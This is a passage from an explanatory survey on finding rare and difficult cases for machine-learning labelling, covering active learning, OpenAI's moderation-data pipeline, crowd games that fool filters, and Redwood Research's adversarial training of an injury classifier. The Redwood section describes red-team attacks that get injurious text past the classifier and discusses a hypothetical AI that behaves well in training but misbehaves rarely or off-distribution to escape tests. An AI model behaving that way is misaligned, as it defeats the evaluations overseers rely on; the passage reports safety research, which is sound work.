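Removing the hard objects nearly doubled the share of large vehicles found using disagreement. So disagreement does not clearly distinguish a lack of data from a lack of visible information.

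Jiang and colleagues report a 30.97% relative improvement on rare objects. Average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed objects and false detections, rose by 13.5 points on large vehicles, from 43.6 to about 57.1. The baseline detector was trained on the same 10% of human labels, with an automatic labeller supplying the rest. A detector trained entirely on human labels scored 60.2, so labels for 3% of the remaining tracks closed about four-fifths of the gap, and labels for 6% closed all of it.

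They also used the true labels, which only an experimenter would have, to choose the tracks on which the detector was most wrong or least confident. On large vehicles, the retrained detector scored 34.1, slightly below the 35.5 from choosing tracks at random. Many of the detector's worst errors were presumably on objects that nobody could have detected from the data.

The study used vehicle length as its test of rarity because it is easy to measure, so it can't show how well the method finds other kinds of rare example. Selecting for low density also misses cases that are common but difficult. About three-quarters of the hard street scenes that Xia and colleagues studied were not rare. Some of the examples the method selects are unusual only because they are mislabelled, as were a few of the boxes among the rarest "vehicles" in the Waymo data.

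### Similarity to a known example

If developers already have a few examples of a rare kind, they can search the pool for more like them. Kothawade and colleagues choose a batch $A$ that has as much as possible in common with a small set $Q$ of known rare examples:

$$I_f(A;Q) = f(A) + f(Q) - f(A \cup Q)$$

The function $f$ measures the variety in a set, and each further example of the same thing adds less to its value. If $A$ resembles $Q$, combining them adds little variety, so $f(A \cup Q)$ is small and the score is high. The first term raises the score when $A$ itself is varied, so the rule does not fill the batch with copies. On image collections with rare classes, the reported improvements over existing active-learning methods were 5% to 18%.

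A single example of a rare case can be enough to find more. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for labelling the meanings of words in online comments, where "bass", for example, usually refers to music and only rarely to the fish. The method takes one dictionary sentence for each meaning and searches among comments in which a language model gives the word similar features. When the rare meaning made up about 1 in 200 uses, the method was 5% more accurate after 100 labels than ordinary active learning. It helped on about two-thirds of the 21 words tested and made no clear difference on the rest.

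Similarity search does not find kinds of cases that nobody has recorded yet. It can also miss unusual examples of a known kind. Given a photograph of a fallen ladder on a motorway, it may find other ladders but miss a mattress on the road.

### Severity of the possible harm

None of these rules accounts for how much damage an error would do, so some recent driving projects rank scenes by danger. *nuReasoning* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate 30-second clips from 1 to 10. Routine driving scores 1 or 2, safety-critical interactions score 7 or 8, and extremely rare events, such as an imminent collision, score 9 or 10. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual clearly changed how the car moved, such as by making it brake or swerve. This excludes clips in which the driver narrowly missed a child without noticing. The ratings also use only the front-facing cameras, so they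 may miss a danger approaching from behind.

Other projects search for scenes that are both rare and dangerous, then have people check the results. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched Waymo's driving logs for ten kinds of difficult scene, such as animals on the road, construction zones and vehicles cutting in. They used fixed rules and models that interpret images, and added some scenes by hand. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People reviewed these and kept 30%, or about 0.03% of the original driving. Because people reviewed only what the search had kept, they could not recover any scene it had discarded.

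Developers can also find rare scenes by counting how often each element appears in written descriptions. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) used a language model to list the elements in each description, gave high scores to elements that few descriptions contained, and selected 1,000 scenes by manually checking the top-ranked ones. An element can't raise a scene's score if the description leaves it out. An unusual combination of common things, such as a cyclist riding the wrong way through a tunnel, may also score low.

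### A model can't be unsure about a class it has never seen

Active learning is harder when a class is extremely rare, because, as Hartford and colleagues write, "standard classifiers cannot be uncertain about classes that they have never observed." Suppose 1 post in 10,000 is a violent threat and the developers begin by labelling 500 random posts. There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 is a threat. A model trained only on harmless posts gives every post in the pool a near-zero probability of being a threat. The entropy of its predictions is then close to zero everywhere, and the small differences in it are unrelated to threats, so the next round of labelling will probably find none either.

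Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, ran into this problem while building a system to keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. As few as 1 page in 10 million could belong to an objectionable category. They tested how well uncertainty sampling found web pages about science as they made these pages rarer among pages on other topics. When 1 page in 10,000 was about science, neither uncertainty sampling nor random choice could reliably find even one in 10,000 attempts.

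A few early examples do not fully solve the problem, because a rare class often consists of several unrelated groups. On a collection of newsgroup posts in which about 1 in 80 was about science, uncertainty sampling did well at first and then stopped improving for long stretches. The model had assigned whole groups of science posts to the common class with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling reached them only after it had used up the posts with less confident predictions. A committee of models designed to favour the rare class mostly had the same problem.

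### Letting people search

Attenberg and Provost's remedy, which they called guided learning, was to have people search for examples instead of waiting for the model to select them. Someone with a search engine can find pages of hate speech in minutes, even if only one page in a million contains it. In their experiments, training on equal numbers of examples from each class improved the model much faster than active learning did, even though the examples weren't chosen to be informative or difficult. This suggests that the main problem with such data is finding any rare examples at all.

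Attenberg and Provost simulated the searching by drawing at random from examples whose labels they already knew, whereas real people tend to find the obvious cases first and search engines favour some results over others. They acknowledged that the simulation could make guided learning look better or worse than it is. They did the work while employed at AdSafe Media, which was using the technique.

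Searching can cost more than labelling. On the newsgroup posts, search and uncertainty sampling gave equal value when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. In practice, the company paid about twice as much per page for search as for labelling when it needed a few hundred examples, though the price would probably rise as easy examples ran out. Having people search until further examples brought little improvement, then using uncertainty sampling to refine the boundary between the classes, worked better than either method alone.

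*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple example to show how finding one dangerous case can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Every case is a number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the dangerous cases form one unbroken interval. Learning a model that is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, but it takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if the developers already know of one dangerous case.

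For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a model that calls everything safe is good enough only if the dangerous interval is no longer than 0.001. The developers therefore have to find any longer interval, which could be anywhere, by checking points about 0.001 apart. Each "safe" label rules out only a small stretch, so this takes about 1,000 labels in the worst case.

Suppose someone has found a dangerous case at 0.37. The left end of the interval must lie between 0 and 0.37. The developers ask about the midpoint, 0.185. If it is dangerous, the left end lies to its left, and otherwise to its right. Each label halves the stretch where the end could lie, so after 10 labels that stretch is less than 0.001 wide. If the developers place the end in the middle of it, they are off by less than 0.0005. Ten more labels locate the right end to the same precision. The total is about 20 labels plus one search, while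 labelling alone might have taken 1,000 labels.

Real dangers seldom form one interval. If there are several, someone has to find a case in each, and finding a case in one doesn't help to find the others. The mathematics also assumes a searcher who always finds a mistake if the model still makes one that further labelling would not correct. A real person can miss such mistakes, so an unsuccessful search doesn't show that none remain.

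Newer tools make this kind of search possible in data that no web search engine covers, such as the terabytes a single test car can record in an hour. According to *SMc2f* (2026), the field is quickly moving towards software that looks for clips matching an engineer's description of a scene in ordinary language. The engineer still has to think of the scene first.

### OpenAI's moderation filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI combined several of these methods to build a filter for sexual, hateful, violent, harassing and self-harm content. Only 0.017% of sampled user prompts contained hateful threats, so finding 100 of them at random would have taken about 590,000 labels. For the rarest categories, the team first prompted GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to write examples for the filter's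 initial training.

In each round, the current filter scored a large random sample of real traffic, and the team chose texts for labelling in three ways. They took texts that scored above a threshold as likely violations, texts that scored near 0.5 as uncertain cases, and some texts at random. The random texts kept part of the data representative and were the only way to catch harmful texts that the filter scored near zero.

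To test the procedure, the team began with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the filter scored 500,000 texts and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts chosen this way contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of random ones. The largest increase was for hateful threats, which made up 0.03% of the random texts and 0.67% of the chosen ones, a share 22.3 times as large. The smallest increase, for sexual content involving minors, was about tenfold. The figure of 22.3 is imprecise because 0.03% of about 6,000 random texts is only two texts, and one more or one fewer would have changed it a great deal. But the increases were large in all eight categories, so the general result does not depend on that figure.

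The selected examples also had to be labelled consistently. Vague instructions had forced labellers to rely on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels made the filter less reliable. The team therefore wrote detailed definitions with many borderline examples, and met regularly to discuss cases where labellers and OpenAI's auditors disagreed.

The team also could not check labellers on random texts, because about 97% of those were harmless and someone who marked everything as harmless would agree with the auditor about 97% of the time. For each category, the auditors instead reviewed ten texts that labellers had marked as undesired, to find false alarms, and ten that the filter had rated as probably undesired, to find violations the labellers had missed. The second check can't reveal a violation that the filter also missed.

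A model can also learn a false pattern from an unbalanced training set. An early filter marked the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, perhaps because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. The team added harmless counterexamples and had staff try to make each new version fail before its release.

### Using a large model's prior knowledge

More recently, researchers have tried to solve the problem of unseen classes with foundation models. These models have already learned from very broad data, so they may recognise a rare class before anyone on the project has labelled an example. In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply a foundation model's probabilities by those of the small model being trained, then calculate the entropy of the result. Among the cases where this entropy is high, people label those the small model is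 least sure about. The other cases enter the training set with the foundation model's answer as their label.

Before making this division, the method reduces the entropy of cases in classes that the foundation model rarely predicts. If the model predicts a class a tenth as often as the most common one, the method multiplies the entropy of cases in that class by 0.1, which makes them more likely to enter the training set without a human check. This adds rare examples with less human labelling, but if the class is safety-critical, the unchecked cases may be the ones that most need human judgement.

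Zhang and colleagues report that the method needed fewer than half as many labels as the best earlier method, but its results varied between datasets. With skewed data on ten kinds of everyday object, it scored 41.5% on new images after people had labelled 20% of the pool, well above the 32.9% of the best earlier rule. But the foundation model alone scored 43.1% with no human labels. On images of human tissue, the foundation model alone scored only 16.1%, while the method scored 57.9%, slightly below the 59.6% of an older rule. The method helped most where the foundation model could already handle the subject, which is least likely to be the case for an unfamiliar danger.

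### Why chosen cases misstate the error rate

Labels collected in these ways can be good for training but give a wrong estimate of how often a model fails. In the earlier example, a model gets 30% of 100 rare cases and 1% of 9,900 common ones wrong, for a true error rate of 1.29%. Suppose people label all the rare cases and 100 of the common ones. They will find about 31 errors in 200 labels, an error rate of 15.5%. This is about twelve times the true rate, because rare cases make up half of the sample but only 1% of all cases.

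Weighting can correct this. If case $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample $S$, and $e_i$ is 1 when the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, an unbiased estimate of the error rate over all $N$ cases is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

In the example, every rare case was certain to enter the sample, so an error on one counts once. Each of the other cases had a 1 in 99 chance, so an error on one counts 99 times. The estimate is $(30 \times 1 + 1 \times 99)/10{,}000 = 1.29\%$, which is correct.

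The estimate can still be unstable. If people happen to find no errors among the 100 common cases, it falls to 0.30%, and if they find two, it rises to 2.28%. The correction also fails when some cases have no chance of selection. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring examples never selects the others, so no weighting can account for them. Hartford and colleagues deal with this by choosing examples at random, with higher probabilities for promising ones and a small minimum probability for all the others. Raising the minimum makes the estimates steadier but uses more labels on unpromising cases.

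The simpler solution is to keep a separate random sample for testing, as OpenAI did with about 5,500 texts from real traffic. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but contains very few rare cases, so developers also need a targeted sample for each rare kind of case they care about.

Selection can also make a model look better than it is. If developers use the same filter to collect training and test examples of a rare kind, both sets will lack the examples that the filter can't recognise. The model may then do well on the test but fail on the examples the filter missed. Attenberg and Provost called this problem "particularly insidious", and in their experience it was worse with automatic filters than with human searchers.

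Waymo's figure of 0.03% has a similar limitation. It includes only driving that the automatic search selected and reviewers confirmed as difficult, so the true share could be higher. To show with 95% confidence that the search missed no more difficult driving than it found, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 randomly chosen miles of the discarded driving and find nothing difficult. That is more than the 6,888 miles the search selected.

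## Can people find failures that the model does not flag?

Uncertainty sampling misses cases that a model gets wrong with high confidence. Researchers call these unknown unknowns, as opposed to known unknowns, which the model gets wrong with low confidence.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. The model can learn to rely on colour and ignore features such as noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Training on a few labelled white dogs would probably correct the mistake, but someone first has to find one.

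People can look for these failures by checking confident answers that an algorithm selects from the model's output. They can also act as adversaries, finding or writing inputs that the model gets wrong.

### Searching among confident answers

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method needs no access to the model's workings or training data. The developers choose a critical answer, one that does harm when it is wrong, such as "this page is harmless". They collect every case where the model gave that answer with confidence above a threshold, which was 65% in the experiments. They also set a limit on how many cases people will label.

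The first stage divides these cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores. If the model is wrong about one white dog, it is probably wrong about others, so the errors should be concentrated in a few groups. Each group also has a short, readable description, which helps developers see what kind of case the model gets wrong.

The second stage decides which group to check next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler must divide the pulls between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that are almost untried. Here each group is a machine, each label is a pull, and each confident error is a payout, less a small deduction for the cost of the label. The algorithm first takes one case from each group. After that, it always picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

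$$\bar{u}(i) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N_i}}$$

where $\bar{u}(i)$ is the average payout from the group so far, $N_i$ is the number of labels spent on it, and $N$ is the number spent on all groups. The second term is large for groups that people have hardly checked.

Suppose people have labelled 40 cases and found 6 errors in 10 labels from group A, 1 in 2 from group B, and 2 in 28 from group C. Leaving out the cost of labels, the values are 0.60 + 0.86 = 1.46 for A, 0.50 + 1.92 = 2.42 for B, and 0.07 + 0.51 = 0.58 for C. The next case comes from B, although A has the higher error rate, because B's error rate is still very uncertain after only two labels.

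A group of cases runs out as people label them, unlike a slot machine, which pays at the same rate however often the gambler plays. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give old results less weight as the group shrinks. If the group had 100 cases left after an earlier label and has 50 left now, that label gets half weight.

They tested the method on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with a model trained only on black dogs and on cats that were not black. The algorithm used many labels on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and few on white cats, which were like the cats in the model's training data. It came closer to an ideal search than random choice, uncertainty sampling or a search for the photographs least like the training data did. On a collection of Amazon reviews, a standard bandit algorithm did slightly better than theirs in the second stage.

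The method works only if the errors cluster and the available features can distinguish the clusters. In three of the four experiments, the researchers had created the blind spot by removing whole subgroups from the training data, so the errors were likely to cluster. They also let the algorithm select 20% of the confident answers for labelling. At that rate, a filter that scores 500,000 texts in a round, as OpenAI's did, could need up to 100,000 labels.

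Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), objected that such a search would miss errors scattered thinly over many groups. They proposed having people describe each image in words and using software to extract the objects they mention. For each confident answer, the system then makes two lists of the most similar images, one based on the words and the other on the model's features. If the lists differ a lot, the answer is probably wrong. In their example, a model that had learned only zebras, birds and trains labelled an image a bird with 99.9% confidence, but a person would have described it as an aeroplane, which it was.

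In one reported experiment, several rounds of labelling and retraining improved the model and lowered its confidence in many of its remaining wrong answers, which makes those answers easier to catch. However, the method needs descriptions of every image in the batch. The experiment used five existing captions for each of 1,000 images, so a project without captions would have to pay for 5,000 descriptions per round.

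### Beat the Machine

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) turned the search for unflagged failures into a paid game. Players tried to find web pages that would fool a filter for hate speech or one for adult content. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. If a filter correctly classifies 95% of hate speech pages and 95% of other pages, it misses hate speech on only about 1 page in 20,000. Someone checking pages at random would find about 1,000 false alarms for each miss.

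Players earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each one that the filter got wrong. Trusted judges decided the correct answer. In the first version, players had to wait between a few minutes and a few hours for the judges, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The researchers then showed them the filter's answer immediately, but most players started submitting harmless pages that the filter had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hate speech that it had missed. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the filter was wrong about them.

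The researchers solved much of this by splitting the game into two tasks. In one, players looked only for offensive pages that the filter passed, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it flagged. The system could then reject irrelevant submissions immediately. Finally, the researchers made the bonus rise with the size of the filter's error. A page that the filter got wrong with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one that it got wrong with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Players also earned a small bonus for pages that the filter got right with low confidence.

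For comparison, student interns checked pages drawn evenly from all levels of the filter's confidence, which finds more errors than random checking. They found errors in 9% of pages with the hate speech filter and 16% with the adult content filter. Among the players' submissions, 27% and just over 25% were errors, respectively. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the filter had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, whereas most of the errors that students found were near misses.

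These percentages probably exaggerate how efficient the game was. Players saw the filter's answer before they decided whether to submit a page, so the count may leave out many failed attempts. Attenberg and colleagues did not report how many errors each method found per hour or per dollar. Even so, ordinary people found many serious errors in filters that did well on standard tests.

The errors also followed patterns. When the researchers trained a new model to tell the players' offensive pages from their harmless ones, it did well on pages it had not seen, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. But it did badly on the errors that students had found, and a model trained on the students' errors did badly on the players' errors. The two methods evidently find different kinds of failure, so neither can replace the other.

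Attenberg and colleagues did not test whether the players' pages improved the filters. They warned that giving too much weight to a model's biggest mistakes can ruin the model, much as a few extreme points can pull a regression line away from the rest.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether training on such failures could make a model extremely reliable (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). It used a harmless task to stand in for a dangerous one. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes the next, which must not introduce an injury to any character. A classifier checks each proposed sentence, and if it blocks one, the language model tries again. Any injury the classifier misses counts as a catastrophe.

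The team wanted a task in which ordinary people could recognise a failure but no simple program could. They began with 166,210 snippets, each a prompt with its next sentence, selected so that about 10% involved a new injury. Labellers could answer "unsure", and the training counted those snippets as injurious. The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each:

| Round | Source of the examples | Training examples | Share labelled injurious |
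|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors wrote snippets while watching the classifier's score | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased | GPT-3 reworded the contractors' snippets, and the team kept versions that the classifier passed | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted | Contractors edited snippets with software that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements | 4,904 | 62% |

Contractors could submit a snippet only if they believed it was injurious and the classifier gave it less than a 5% chance of being so. Labellers agreed with the contractors on fewer than half of the manual examples. Many of the submissions were therefore borderline cases or not failures at all, and the labellers' review kept them from entering the training data with the wrong label.

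To compare the classifiers fairly, the team kept the training set the same size by removing one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one it added. Contractors then attacked the first and last classifiers. The table shows the average time they took to find a new failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 minutes (12–14) | 20 minutes (16–24) |
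| After all three rounds | 26 minutes (24–29) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training doubled the time people took to find a failure with the tool and slightly more than doubled it without. The final classifier caught most of the tool-assisted examples that had fooled earlier versions. Examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones almost as often, so the training had not created most of its weaknesses.

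The increase is statistically clear, but it is small for a safety measure. Someone using the tool could still get an injury past the final classifier in less than half an hour. But the experiment is strong evidence that people can find failures that random checks almost never reveal. The team estimated that finding a single failure of the first classifier by labelling random outputs would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Most of that saving comes from searching deliberately, since the tool itself only cut the time from 20 minutes to 13. The two costs are not directly comparable, because a failure that someone has constructed may be one that the system would hardly ever encounter.

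### What two misses in 2,447 can show

The team also tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets that it had not selected for injuries. At least two people labelled each snippet, and 2,447 were injurious. The first classifier missed two of these, the classifier from the manual round missed three, and those from the later rounds each missed two.

Two misses in 2,447 is a false-negative rate of 0.08%, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. If the true rate is $q$, the expected number of misses is $\lambda = 2{,}447q$. Because misses are rare, the probability of exactly $k$ of them is very close to $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$, the Poisson distribution. The upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which two or fewer misses would have only a 2.5% chance:

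$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right) = 0.025$$

This gives $\lambda \approx 7.22$, and dividing by 2,447 gives 0.30%. The lower end is the rate at which two or more misses would have a 2.5% chance:

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}(1 + \lambda) = 0.025$$

Here $\lambda \approx 0.242$, which gives 0.01%. The upper end of the interval is about 30 times the lower end.

A test like this can't show whether adversarial training halved the miss rate or doubled it. Even if the final classifier had missed nothing, that would have proved little. If it were no better than the first classifier and the two had made two misses between them, there would be a one in four chance that both misses came from the first. With only two misses, a single wrong label also matters a great deal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate, using a separate random sample for each classifier, the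 team would have needed about 47 misses from the first one. That would require around 57,000 injurious snippets, which would take more than 2 million random snippets to find.

The first classifier missed so little because it blocked any sentence that it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. As a result, each of the four classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. People who compared the filtered stories with unfiltered ones saw almost no difference in quality, because the language model could replace a blocked sentence with another. A hospital can't replace a patient's scan with another, so a person would need to check each false alarm.

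Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an AXRP podcast interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The team had hoped to raise the classifier's reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% and beyond, but adversarial training did not measurably improve it on ordinary stories. He also thought other kinds of attack would probably still work.

He explained why both measurements matter if a future AI system behaves well in training but has harmful aims. Such a system might misbehave only in a situation unlike anything in training, a danger that the attacks loosely imitate. It might also misbehave at random, so rarely that a test would probably miss it but often enough to happen eventually in use. Redwood's random test could detect this second kind of misbehaviour only if it was not too rare.

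### The team's reassessment

The Redwood team later said its first public account of the project had been too positive. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

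This was a much worse failure than most of those that the contractors had found. In the original study, one researcher had rated ten snippets written against each classifier, without knowing which was which, and those that fooled the final classifier seemed less severe. The worst of them only implied that a character's father had died, whereas the worst for the first classifier described a character who had lost a hand. This drop in severity may reflect only what the contractors were looking for, rather than progress. The team had asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to stay close to the border of the definition. The contractors therefore gave the classifier few examples of blatant injuries that it would miss. *Beat the Machine* had a similar weakness, because its bonus depended on the filter's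 confidence and not on how offensive the page was.

The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of the attack itself. Contractors often reused a trick that worked, and snippets edited word by word can look different from ordinary fan fiction. A classifier that becomes more likely to flag such text will resist the same attack for longer, even if it is no better at recognising injuries. This would explain why the time to find a failure doubled while the miss rate on ordinary stories did not visibly change, though the test had so few misses that it could have failed to detect a real improvement.

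A follow-up analysis suggested that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. At the usual threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples as harmless, although labellers had judged about two-thirds of them injurious. Any resistance it had gained must have come from differences between very low scores.

But the team did not treat this as strong evidence against adversarial training, because its own choices could explain the failure. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it learned from only a few thousand tool-assisted examples. The team updated it only once during the last round of attacks, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. More frequent updates would have forced them to find new tricks, and eventually to write failures that looked like ordinary stories. Paying contractors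 for severe failures would also have made the examples more useful.

The task was also a problem, because a classifier can miss an injury by misunderstanding the sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes with or without adversarial training. The researchers were more worried about harm that only a capable system could cause, such as breaking into a data centre. Such a system is able to avoid the harm but must learn not to cause it. They concluded that extreme reliability would be hard to achieve, but that the project gave little evidence about what a better-run attempt could achieve.

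### When do the gains carry over?

Redwood could not tell whether its adversarial examples had helped on ordinary stories. Two controlled studies from 2021 measured the effect of such examples more directly, on tasks where models fail often enough for the failures to be counted. Both used language models much smaller than current ones, so their exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups, all of which wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool the language model ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions without a model. All workers received 75 cents for five questions, and those with a model earned another 15 cents each time it answered wrongly.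 The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, all about the same passages. One contained only adversarial questions that had fooled BERT. Another contained a random selection of all the questions people had written to try to fool BERT, whether or not they had worked. The last contained ordinary questions. The table shows the percentage of answers from a third model, RoBERTa, that exactly matched the reference after training on each set.

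| Test questions | Trained on successful attacks | Trained on all attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP, also written to fool a model | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD, on Wikipedia | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA, on news articles | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA, on general knowledge | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions, including some from earlier projects, but usually worsened results on other kinds of questions. When the model was BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside collections. Workers were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference comes from how they wrote the questions and not from who chose to take part.

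One likely reason is that people paid to fool a model concentrate on its weak points. In samples of 100 questions each, 18 of the questions written to fool BERT required reasoning about numbers, compared with 11 of those that did fool it and 7 of the ordinary questions. People trying to fool BERT also asked fewer questions about people and dates, which it probably answered well. With ELECTRA, however, the number of numerical questions hardly differed between the groups.

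On most tests, a random selection of attempts was better training data than the successful attacks alone. A developer who keeps only the model's failures narrows the data and throws away useful examples. Adding ordinary data also helped. When Kaushik and colleagues combined the random selection of attempts with 23,100 existing questions, RoBERTa scored 46.7% on TriviaQA and 46.5% on DROP, compared with 48.0% and 40.2% when they added more ordinary questions instead. When they added successful attacks, it still scored only 38.8% on TriviaQA. Kaushik and colleagues also describe similar evidence from Adversarial NLI, an earlier project in which people attacked a model over three rounds. Training on a mixture of the original and adversarial examples improved the model on the original test too.

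Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds on a smaller task, in which a model reads one of ten passages and decides whether a statement follows from it. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. Other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers kept a statement only if three out of three or four out of five agreed. This removed many ambiguous statements of the kind that had troubled Redwood.

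The test used 979 statements that researchers had written about the same ten passages without trying to fool a model. After the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements gave the best results. But their benefit soon levelled off, while adversarial statements continued to improve the model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written to fool a regularly updated model scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements. People scored 93.2%.

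An adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so the method is a poor choice for a small budget but becomes worthwhile once further ordinary examples bring little improvement. The advantage was also smaller for ALBERT, a newer model that the attacks had not targeted. It reached 85.8% accuracy with the adversarial statements and 83.1% with the ordinary ones, which is 16% fewer errors.

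Attacks on a regularly updated model were better training data than attacks on a fixed one, which fits the Redwood team's view that it should have updated its classifier more often. The statements in the updated group became more complex from round to round and resembled one another less. Workers had to find new tricks as the model learned to handle the old ones.

Wallace and colleagues found no such benefit on two established tests about other texts, where all three models scored about the same as the model they had started from. The ordinary statements didn't help either, so the cause may be that all the training data came from only ten passages.

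The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their methods differed. Kaushik and colleagues collected attacks in a single round and tested the models mostly on unfamiliar material, where training on the attacks usually made them perform worse. Wallace and colleagues collected attacks over 20 rounds and found a clear improvement on ordinary statements, but only on those about passages that the attackers had covered many times. These results suggest that people should attack a filter or a diagnostic model on the same range of cases that it will handle in use and continue after the first easy successes, and that developers should mix the resulting examples with ordinary ones. Neither study measured errors as rare as those of Redwood's classifier, where even a large improvement would be hard to detect.

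## How reliable are people at labelling exactly these cases?

People label rare cases and difficult cases badly, but for different reasons. When true cases are rare, even a careful labeller's false alarms outnumber the true cases, and people also become worse at noticing them. When cases are difficult, people make mistakes that their colleagues are likely to make too, and they sometimes disagree even when nobody is wrong.

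### What a positive label is worth

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 scans shows a dangerous finding, and that a labeller catches 90% of these scans and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 scans, the labeller flags 90 of the 100 true cases and 999 of the 99,900 others. Only 90 of the 1,089 positive labels, about 8%, are right.

If $p$ is the prevalence, $s$ the share of true cases that the labeller catches and $f$ the share of other cases that the labeller wrongly flags, the share of positive labels that are right is

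$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is small, the share depends mainly on $f$. A labeller who caught every true case but flagged 1% of the others would raise the share only to 9%, while one who caught 90% of the true cases and flagged 0.1% of the others would raise it to 47%.

Developers can also ask more people to label each scan. The table shows the results for 100,000 scans, assuming labellers err independently, so that one person's mistake on a scan doesn't make another person's more likely.

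| Rule for a positive label | True cases caught (of 100) | False flags | Positive labels that are right | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller flags it | 90 | 999 | 8% | 100,000 |
| Two labellers both flag it | 81 | 10 | 89% | 101,000 |
| At least two of three flag it | 97 | 30 | 77% | 202,000 |
| Either of two flags it | 99 | 1,988 | 5% | 199,000 |

Requiring two people to agree adds only about 1% to the labelling work, because the second person needs to see only the 1,089 scans the first person flagged. But nobody rechecks the scans the first person passed, and the share of true cases caught drops from 90% to 81%. Catching more cases would require labelling nearly every scan twice.

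Wrong labels do the most obvious damage in a test set. If developers tested a perfect model against the single labeller's answers, it would appear to miss 92% of the positives, because it would correctly label the 999 false positives as negative. Random errors matter less in training. A scan with the finding has a 90% chance of a positive label and any other scan has a 1% chance, so a model that learns these two probabilities can still tell the scans apart. But learning them takes many examples, and rare cases provide few. A few wrong labels may have done much of the damage in the Road Runner experiment. The model can also be misled if the errors aren't random, as is often the case with difficult examples.

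### Why two labellers make the same mistake

Suppose that 500 of the 999 false flags are on harmless shadows that look so much like the finding that every labeller flags them. A second opinion removes nearly all of the other 499 false flags but none of these 500. The share of positive labels that are right then rises from 8% to only 14%, instead of 89%. Even with only 50 such shadows, it would rise to only 58%.

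More generally, let $q_i$ be the chance that a labeller gets case $i$ wrong, and $\bar{q}$ its average over all cases. If two people judge each case separately, the chance that both get a randomly chosen case wrong is

$$E[q_i^2] = \bar{q}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q_i)$$
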